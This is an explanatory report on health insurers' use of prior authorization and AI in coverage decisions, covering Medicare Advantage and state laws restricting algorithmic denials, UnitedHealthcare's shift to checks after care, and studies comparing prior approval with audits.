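In Medicare Advantage, federal rules allow software to assist with coverage decisions but require the plan to consider the individual patient. CMS explained this in a February 2024 memo, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations quotes. A plan breaks the rules if it bases a decision on data about many patients and ignores the patient's own records and the doctor's recommendation. Under the memo, a plan may use software to predict the length of a stay, as nH Predict does, but it cannot end coverage based on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient.

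The same standards apply after care is given, so a Medicare Advantage plan cannot refuse to pay for an echocardiogram as unnecessary just because the cardiologist orders more of them than other cardiologists do. It has to consider the patient who had the scan. But the rules don't stop the plan from using the cardiologist's outlier score to decide whose records to request.

CMS proposed additional guardrails on AI in December 2024 but left them out of the final rule in April 2025. Mello and colleagues point out another weakness in the existing federal standards, which do not require plans to have a process for ensuring that they comply.

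California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter about who decides: software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue may decide that care is unnecessary, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. An insurer's tool also may not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients. The law covers review before, during and after care, so an insurer could not avoid it by postponing review until the bill arrives.

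Other states passed their own versions in 2025. Texas's SB 815 bars companies that review care from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". An automated recommendation that a doctor routinely follows might break this rule, though a court would probably have to decide. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to personally review each refusal based on medical necessity, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. It explicitly covers claims as well as prior authorization. Nebraska's LB 77 is weaker because it only prohibits using an algorithm as the sole basis for a refusal.

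| Rule | Refusing treatment in advance | Refusing a bill as medically unnecessary | Choosing which providers to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | Yes | Yes | No |
| California SB 1120 | Yes | Yes | Not directly |
| Texas SB 815 | Yes | Yes | No, with an exception for fraud detection |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Yes | Yes | No |

The Texas law lets insurers go on using AI for administrative support and to detect fraud, an exception that could matter for UnitedHealthcare. A model that flags impossible bills would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether the exception covers a model that flags cardiologists who order too many scans, since overuse usually isn't fraud. The company may not need the exception if the model only selects claims and a doctor makes each decision independently.

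These laws also cover only decisions about medical necessity, which leaves out many of the ways an insurer can pay less. For example, software might price a long visit as a short one, which is a coding dispute, or refuse a claim because the practice sent its records late, which is a dispute about a deadline. Neither generally requires anyone to judge whether the patient needed the care, so the physician-review rules would not normally apply. Software could therefore reduce a cardiologist's payment by itself without breaking those rules, although the provider's contract or other payment laws might still prevent it.

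The state laws protect only some patients, because federal law largely overrides them for Medicare Advantage and self-funded employer plans. SB 1120 therefore would not have helped a Californian in Gene Lokken's position, who would have had to rely on the federal rules and the plan's own promises.

### The November 2026 review

UnitedHealth Group has also commissioned outside reviews of its practices. In the latest, FTI Consulting and Rubrum Advising reviewed UnitedHealthcare's medical policies, which set out when the company considers a treatment necessary. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Care Services Management Report and Context* (2026), the firms examined how the company writes and updates these policies and looked closely at nine. They found clinical research to support all nine and praised the team of more than 80 people responsible for the policies. Their suggestions were mostly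 about documentation and a more standardized format.

The reviewers did not examine how the company applies the policies. Pifer Parduhn considers this omission important for the more than 48 million people in its plans. Even with a medically sound policy on echocardiograms, the company could wrongly refuse a scan because whoever reviewed the request missed a note about the patient's heart murmur. No one can tell from the nine policies how often this happens. The company's summary of the review doesn't mention AI.

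An earlier review by FTI, which looked at 62 audits by regulators, came closer to the question. Reporting the results in December 2025, UnitedHealth Group said its Medicaid and commercial plans were "100% compliant" with accredited standards. Its summary gives no such figure for Medicare, although the audits covered Medicare plans too. Healthcare Dive reported that the reviews released that month pointed to ongoing problems in how UnitedHealthcare reviews and approves care, and that the company promised improvements.

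Reviewers could test Noel's assurance by taking a sample of refusals, including refusals of bills, and finding out whether software had selected each case or recommended the result. They would also need to know how long the clinician spent on each case and how often clinicians disagreed with the software. UnitedHealthcare presumably has most of this information.

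## Whether checking after care can replace approval before it

Noel's assurance about AI concerns how UnitedHealthcare refuses care. It leaves open whether the company can stop requiring approval for so many services without paying for more unnecessary ones. UnitedHealthcare has not set out a full argument that it can, but its statements and those of its supporters suggest one with four parts:

- Insurers approve nearly all requests for these services, so reviewing them achieves little.
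- A small number of providers account for most unnecessary care, so an insurer can leave the rest alone.
- Checks after care recover enough money, or discourage enough unnecessary care, to make up for the lost reviews.
- Patients and doctors are better off without the delays and paperwork.

The company doesn't need all four to be true for every service. For example, if requiring approval for hernia repairs never prevented an unnecessary one, the company can drop the requirement without replacing it.

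### What approval rates leave out

An insurer's approval rate counts only the requests that doctors send. A prior authorization requirement can also deter doctors from ordering care, either because they expect a refusal or because they think the paperwork isn't worth the trouble, and the approval rate doesn't measure that effect.

*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of prior authorization for prescription drugs, using data from 2007 to 2015. Private plans provide Medicare's drug coverage, and people with low incomes get a subsidy and pay almost nothing for the drugs their plan covers. When such a person's plan closes or becomes too expensive for the subsidy, Medicare assigns them to another at random unless they choose one themselves, and about 91% stay in the plan Medicare assigns. For many drugs, only some of these plans required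 prior authorization, so the researchers could compare similar people who differed mainly in whether they needed approval.

Requiring approval for a drug reduced the number of people who took it by 26.9% and spending on it by 21.9%. Brot and colleagues say these results refute the claim that, because insurers approve most requests, prior authorization hardly affects what patients get.

An insurer can truthfully advertise a 96% approval rate even when its approval requirement keeps more than a quarter of patients from getting a drug. Suppose 1,000 patients would take the drug if it needed no approval, but only 731 take it with the requirement. Brot and colleagues had no data on the requests themselves, so they use a refusal rate of 4%, based on earlier studies. At that rate, doctors sent about 761 requests, the insurer refused 30, and the doctors of the other 239 patients never asked. Even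 at a refusal rate of 15%, the highest in the earlier studies, the insurer's statistics would leave out 140 patients whose doctors never asked.

About half of the patients who did not get the restricted drug took another drug of the same type, and the rest took nothing. The researchers suspect that some patients learned of the requirement at the pharmacy and never went back to their doctor. Patients with many chronic conditions were much more likely than patients with none to switch drugs.

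The prior authorization requirements saved about $96 per person per year, or 3.6% of drug spending, and cost doctors and insurers about $10 in paperwork. The $10 is an estimate, but savings and paperwork costs would roughly balance only if each request cost $200, about nine times the researchers' figure, and insurers refused 15% of requests. In a comment for the Harris School of Public Policy (2023), Brot warned against assuming that administrative costs are waste, because "bureaucracy may be there for a reason".

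Whether the requirements were worthwhile also depends on how much patients valued the drugs they went without. Brot and colleagues estimated that these patients would have been willing to pay between $56 and $207 a year for them. The low figure applies if the requirements deterred the people who valued the drugs least, and the high one if they deterred people at random. The net saving of $86 falls within this range, so we can't tell from the study whether it outweighed the loss to patients. The evidence on health was also inconclusive, as the data are compatible with both serious harm and significant benefit.

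The study weakens the argument from approval rates but gives some support to UnitedHealthcare's choice of services. The insurers had mostly restricted expensive drugs that few people take. When the researchers simulated extending prior authorization to every unrestricted drug, the paperwork cost more than the requirement saved, because doctors would have had to send so many requests for patients who clearly needed the drug. Many patients who get colonoscopies and joint injections also clearly need them.

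Whether prior authorization saves money also depends on the price of the service. Brot and colleagues put the cost of a request at about $22.50, of which the insurer pays about $4 and the doctor's practice the rest. At that rate, 1,000 requests cost $22,500. To offset that cost, the requirement would have to prevent 23 scans at $1,000 each, or 225 injections at $100 each. An insurer that approves 98% of requests for each service might therefore be right to drop the requirement for the injection but keep it for the scan.

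The deterrence effect for UnitedHealthcare's services could be quite different from 27%. A doctor earns little or nothing from writing a prescription, but a cardiologist who owns the scanner earns a fee for each scan and so has more reason to finish the paperwork. The same fee gives the cardiologist a reason to order more scans once nobody checks them in advance.

Larry Levitt of KFF told Managed Healthcare Executive's *FAQ* (2026) that insurers' willingness to cut prior authorization suggests "these denials may not be saving much money in the end". This is plausible, especially since insurers pay little of the paperwork cost and would normally keep a requirement that saved them even a small amount. But UnitedHealthcare was also under heavy public pressure and may have given up some savings to relieve it.

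### How concentrated unnecessary care is

Watching outliers can replace a blanket requirement only if the outliers provide a large share of the unnecessary care. Suppose 1,000 cardiologists order 100 scans each, and 7,000 of these 100,000 scans are unnecessary. The insurer correctly identifies the 50 worst cardiologists and persuades them to stop ordering unnecessary scans. If every cardiologist was ordering seven unnecessary scans, the insurer prevents 350, or 5% of the unnecessary scans. If the worst 50 were ordering 70 each, it prevents 3,500, or half.

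It is hard to measure which case is closer to reality, because identifying unnecessary care requires reading a great many patients' records. The indirect evidence varies by type of care. Prescribing of controlled drugs is highly concentrated. The 0.2% of prescribers who received Medicare's warning letters or were in the control group wrote about 10% of the prescriptions. By contrast, inappropriate echocardiograms were about as common among cardiologists as among general internists in the study of three hospitals, though that study didn't compare individual doctors.

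Overuse is likely to be widespread when the way insurers pay encourages it. Medicare generally pays a hospital a fixed amount for an admission, however long the patient stays. This made stays of two days or less very profitable, and they accounted for 31% of Medicare stays at the average hospital in 2010 (Shi 2023, *Monitoring for Waste*). When many hospitals respond to the same incentive, comparing them won't reveal much of the overuse.

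*Beyond Measurement and Reward* describes a 2011 proposal by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, to require prior authorization only for outliers. Doctors who ordered unusually many MRI, CT or PET scans, after adjustment for their mix of patients, would have needed approval for them. Congress adopted a form of the idea in 2014, to start in 2020. CMS paused the program in 2024 before any outliers had to get approval, so it did not test whether the approach works.

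MedPAC's proposal is stricter than Noel's, because outliers would have to justify each scan before performing it. It would also be easier to evaluate, because an insurer could count the scans outliers ordered before and after the requirement took effect, and would have a doctor's explanation for each one.

According to *Beyond Measurement and Reward*, prior authorization works best for expensive, planned treatments when doctors' practices vary and there is fairly strong evidence about who should get them. Flagging unusual billing also depends on that variation. UnitedHealthcare chose services for which it approved nearly every request. If that is because most doctors order them sensibly, the software will find little to flag, but there will also be little inappropriate care to catch.

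### Audits of hospital stays

Shi studied a program that resembles UnitedHealthcare's plan in several ways. Traditional Medicare hires private companies, called recovery audit contractors, to find payments it should not have made. Their software flags suspicious claims, and a nurse or medical coder then usually reads the patient's records. In 2011 Medicare began letting the contractors challenge hospital stays as unnecessary. The contractors kept 9% to 12.5% of the money they recovered.

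At the program's peak, the contractors audited 4% of all Medicare admissions and reclaimed about $1 million a year from the average hospital. In 2011, 57% of their manual reviews of claims they found suspicious turned up no payment error, 37% found that Medicare had paid too much, and 6% found that it had paid too little.

Each contractor covered a separate region, and some audited far more aggressively than others. Shi compared nearby hospitals on opposite sides of a regional border, before and after 2011. For each additional percentage point of admissions that the contractors audited, a hospital's Medicare admissions fell 1.9% by 2012. Short stays fell by 4.6%, while longer ones hardly changed.

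Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it paid the contractors. By 2015, a one-percentage-point increase in a hospital's 2011 audit rate had cost Medicare about $88,000 and saved it $2.08 million, of which $232,000 was reclaimed payments. The other 89% came from admissions that the audits deterred. That share would be 72% if Medicare had kept all the money it reclaimed, but it returned much of it to hospitals in a 2014 settlement.

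These figures leave out what hospitals spent to comply, which was $178 to $218 for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Adding hospitals' costs to Medicare's lowers the return to between $4 and $5 per dollar. Most of hospitals' extra spending came in the first year. Shi attributes it partly to software that checks whether an admission meets Medicare's rules, which hospitals were more likely to install if they faced more audits.

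To find out whether patients suffered, Shi used a 2013 rule that barred the contractors from challenging stays that lasted past two midnights. A patient who reached the emergency department at 11 p.m. would pass the first midnight in an hour, while one who arrived at 1 a.m. would take 23 hours. The later patient's admission was therefore more likely to be audited, even if the two were equally ill.

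After the rule took effect, hospitals in Florida admitted fewer of the patients who arrived after midnight and kept more of them under observation, which counts as outpatient care. These patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. The same was true of moderately ill patients, whose chance of admission fell by as much as 25%. Return visits are an imperfect measure of health, and Shi could not observe deaths in these data. Still, if hospitals had not been admitting people who needed it, we would expect some of them to come back.

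The study provides good evidence that checks after care can change what providers do, but it is less clear that they would work as well for UnitedHealthcare's services. A hospital stay costs thousands of dollars, so paying a nurse to read the records makes sense. Suppose a review costs an insurer $60 and finds an overpayment 37% of the time. The insurer recovers an average of $1,850 for a $5,000 stay but only $37 for a $100 joint injection, so it loses money reviewing injections unless the fear of more reviews deters enough other injections.

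Deterrence also requires providers to know that someone is checking. Hospitals almost certainly knew about the audits, because the contractors were taking money back from them. A gastroenterologist who read only UnitedHealthcare's September memo would have no reason to be more careful after 1 October.

The less abrasive approach Noel hopes for may also be hard to combine with savings like Medicare's. Hospitals complained so much about the audits that Medicare paused the program in 2014. If UnitedHealthcare only calls its outliers and never asks for money back, its program will be gentler than the one Shi studied but could save much less.

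Shi found that admissions didn't rebound when the contractors cut back their audits in 2014 and 2015, perhaps because hospitals had already changed their procedures. An insurer might therefore be able to check closely for a year or two after dropping a requirement and then ease off. But Medicare had described the pause as temporary, and the contractors could look back three years, so hospitals may have stayed careful because they expected the audits to resume.

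### Ambulance rides to dialysis

Eliason, League and colleagues (2025), in *Ambulance Taxis*, compared prior authorization with action after the fact for the same service, ambulance rides to dialysis. People whose kidneys have failed usually need dialysis three times a week. Medicare pays for an ambulance only if traveling any other way would be unsafe, for instance because the patient cannot get out of bed. Many patients who rode did not qualify, and some companies paid them to ride. Medicare spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million of these rides between 2003 and 2017.

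At first, the government relied mainly on lawsuits. Eliason and colleagues found 43 criminal and 26 civil cases over about 25 years. Medicare then introduced prior authorization in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina in December 2014, and in five more states and Washington, D.C., in January 2016. Because the requirement began at different times, the researchers could compare places that had it with places that did not yet have it. They also compared places with and without lawsuits.

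Prior authorization reduced spending on the rides by 68% over two years. A criminal case reduced spending in its district by about 19%, though that estimate has a wide margin of error, and civil cases had no detectable effect. The researchers say prosecution did little because fraudulent companies were unlikely to be caught and often couldn't repay what they had taken.

Requiring prior authorization for ambulance rides to dialysis did not appear to harm Medicare patients. Eliason and colleagues found that dialysis sessions, hospital stays and deaths barely changed after the requirement began, and they could rule out a fall of more than 0.6% in dialysis sessions. The results were similar for patients who had previously taken at least 100 rides, the group most likely to have trouble getting to dialysis without an ambulance. They note that a federally funded evaluation also found lower spending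 on these rides.

The results also suggest that many companies provided unnecessary rides. The number of companies offering rides fell by about 25%, much less than spending did, so the average company still in business must have billed less than half as much as the average company had before. An insurer that removed only the most extreme companies would probably have missed much of the waste.

| | Brot and colleagues | Shi | Eliason and colleagues |
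|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Prescription drugs | Hospital stays | Ambulance rides to dialysis |
| Check before care | Use fell 26.9% | Not studied | Spending fell 68% |
| Check after care | Not studied | Admissions fell 1.9% per extra percentage point audited | Spending fell about 19% after criminal cases, with no detectable change after civil ones |
| Patients' health | Inconclusive | No increase in return visits | No harm found |

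In the ambulance study, Medicare approved only 35% of requests in the first year and between 57% and 66% in later years. UnitedHealthcare ended prior authorization for services for which it had approved nearly every request, so the study doesn't show that it should have kept the requirement for colonoscopies.

An ambulance request also affects much more spending than most requests do. A request for a hernia repair covers one operation, while patients who used the ambulance rides took about 20 a month. At Medicare's base rate of about $272 a ride, one request could determine more than $5,000 of spending a month.

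The Justice Department also has to prove its case in court, while UnitedHealthcare can hold a claim, ask for records or deduct money from a provider's next payment. Most of its network providers expect to go on billing the company, so they can't easily disappear with the money as a fraudulent ambulance company can. The insurer's checks after care should therefore work better than prosecution did, though they will still miss providers whose billing looks normal.

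None of the three studies compares prior authorization with audits for the same service, which is the comparison that matters most for UnitedHealthcare. Shi compared more and less auditing of hospital stays that had not needed prior approval. Audits can reduce unnecessary care, but we don't know whether they can reduce it as much as prior authorization does.

### What patients and doctors gain

In the AMA's 2026 survey, 95% of physicians said prior authorization delays care. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 79% said it leads patients to abandon recommended treatment, and more than one in four said it had caused a serious adverse event, such as a hospitalization, permanent impairment or death.

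The survey shows that most doctors are familiar with these problems, but it doesn't measure how often they happen. A doctor who has seen one serious event in a career gives the same answer as one who sees them every month, so "one in four doctors" could correspond to a very small share of patients. The AMA also lobbies against prior authorization (Tradeoffs, 2023), and doctors who are angry about prior authorization may be more likely to respond.

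Surveys of patients don't have that conflict of interest, and they also find widespread problems. In a KFF poll published in February 2026, 32% of insured adults called prior authorization a major burden, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Undark's *Will AI Fix Prior Authorization — or Make It Worse?* (2026) cites a Commonwealth Fund survey of working-age adults with private insurance. About one in five said that an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a family member in 2025. Among people whose prior authorization request was refused, 41% said the refusal delayed their care and more than a quarter said their health problem got worse. These are patients' own judgments, and some patients might have got worse even if the care had been approved.

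Most of this harm comes from refusals, and the October cut will prevent few of them because the company chose services it almost always approved. The cut will mainly spare patients a wait. That wait was probably short for most of them, but it could still mean a second appointment, for example when a doctor would otherwise have given an injection at the first visit. Some patients never come back for the second appointment, and refusal rates don't include them.

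The cut saves doctors some paperwork. If a practice sends 20% of its requests to UnitedHealthcare and the company no longer requires 30% of those, the practice saves 6% of the 13 hours a week that the AMA survey found, or about 47 minutes a week per physician. A practice that mostly does the procedures on the list would save much more.

Checks after care add some of that work back, but probably not all of it. Under prior authorization, a practice that does 1,000 scans sends 1,000 requests. If the insurer instead asks for records as often as Medicare's contractors did at their peak, the practice sends 40 sets of records. Even if each set takes several times as long as a request, the practice spends less time on paperwork. But it could lose payment for scans it has already done.

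This may be why the four surgeons who spoke to Becker's ASC Review about the May announcement had mixed reactions. Michael Knudsen, an orthopedic surgeon in New York, found it encouraging but said its effect would depend on which services the company chose. Zain Allison complained about having to justify operations by phone to doctors from other specialties, which surgeons don't have to do when a procedure no longer needs approval. Justin Iorio, an orthopedic surgeon in Fayetteville, New York, warned that an insurer can refuse payment retroactively whether or not it required approval.

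Brad Segebarth, a spine surgeon in North Carolina, is leading a study of planned spine surgeries that insurers initially refused to authorize. He said insurers eventually authorized almost all of them, but only after delays and unnecessary spending to meet their criteria. If so, prior authorization raised the cost of these patients' care, and dropping it could save money even without a check afterward. But his study wouldn't include patients whose surgeons never requested authorization.

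Insurers also wrongly refuse payment after care, and they may do so more often than they wrongly refuse approval before it. The health department's inspector general reviewed refusals by Medicare Advantage plans in a 2022 report. Among refused prior authorization requests, 13% met Medicare's coverage rules, compared with 18% of refused payment requests, according to *Prior Authorization and Other Utilization Management Approaches*, a policy paper from the research institute AIR. Most of the mistakes in the sample came from human error or the plans' claims systems.

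When an insurer wrongly refuses to pay after care, patients usually don't bear the cost, but some could be billed. AIR notes that hospitals could seek payment from patients when a plan reversed its approval of an admission. CMS has since restricted these reversals. AIR also warns that removing prior authorization could raise patients' premiums.

Delay can also benefit the insurer financially. A Medicare Advantage plan receives a fixed monthly payment for each member and can invest the money until it pays providers. AIR points out that this gives plans a reason to delay payments. Prepayment review could delay them as easily as prior authorization, so a doctor who no longer waits for approval might instead wait longer to be paid.

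### Medicare adds prior authorization

While UnitedHealthcare was preparing to drop prior authorization requirements, the federal government was adding some to traditional Medicare, which had rarely used them. In January 2026 CMS started the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) program in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The program runs until December 2031 and uses AI and human clinical review to decide on requests. CMS chose services it considers vulnerable to overuse, fraud and abuse, including skin and tissue substitutes, implants that stimulate nerves electrically, and arthroscopic surgery for knee arthritis.

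CMS was also pressing private insurers to ease prior authorization, so Undark describes the administration as "of two minds". The two policies are easier to reconcile because they involve different kinds of services. WISeR covers a few treatments that CMS suspects many patients don't need, as was the case with ambulance rides to dialysis. UnitedHealthcare's list is mostly routine care that the company almost always approved. It would be reasonable to require approval for nerve stimulators and not for hernia repairs.

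The way CMS pays for the reviews is harder to defend. The companies that do them earn a share of "averted expenditures", CMS's term for the money Medicare saves by not paying for a service. For example, a company with a 10% share would earn $1,000 for refusing a $10,000 implant and nothing for approving it. AIR suggests prohibiting payment based on the number of refusals, because such payment rewards reviewers for refusing care that meets Medicare's rules.

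Medicare's recovery contractors had a similar incentive, but they challenged care that patients had already received, and they earned no fee if the hospital appealed successfully. Under WISeR, a wrong refusal can leave a patient in pain while the doctor contests it, and some patients may give up without appealing.

In July, Undark had no published CMS results to report. The magazine relied on Zena Wolf, a researcher at the Center for Health & Democracy, who cited investigations by The Washington Post, KFF Health News and The Seattle Times that found delays and refusals in all six states in the first few months. Her selection of investigations may be one-sided, because she was writing in the newsletter that also published Wendell Potter's criticisms of WISeR. The investigations show that patients have had problems, but not how many, or whether the program has prevented unnecessary operations.

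In a 2025 AMA survey that Undark cites, 61% of doctors worried that AI would increase refusals of care they consider necessary. CMS could eventually test this by comparing the six WISeR states with the rest of the country. Good results would support AI-assisted approval for treatments prone to abuse, but would provide little evidence that UnitedHealthcare can find unusual billing after care, which is a different task.

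### Whether the cuts will last

The benefits to patients and doctors depend on UnitedHealthcare not reinstating the requirements it cut. Levitt told Managed Healthcare Executive that patients will welcome voluntary cuts, "but there's no guarantee they'll last in the absence of regulation". AIR has the same concern about the insurers' 2025 pledge and says it is unclear how CMS will measure compliance.

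Congress is unlikely to settle the matter soon. The House Ways and Means Committee voted unanimously in July 2026 for the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, which would turn existing requirements for Medicare Advantage plans, such as deadlines for decisions, into law. As AcademyHealth (2026) complains, nearly all of the current reforms deal with how prior authorization works, not whether insurers should use it, so a plan could comply with all of them and still require approval for every colonoscopy.

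UnitedHealthcare is most likely to bring back a requirement if spending on a service rises sharply after the change and its checks on outliers don't bring it down. That could happen even if every doctor behaves honestly. If 1,000 gastroenterologists each do 5% more colonoscopies, the insurer's colonoscopy costs rise by 5% and none of them becomes an outlier. Calling doctors one at a time would achieve little, and the company would have to choose between accepting the higher cost, paying less for the procedure, and requiring approval again.
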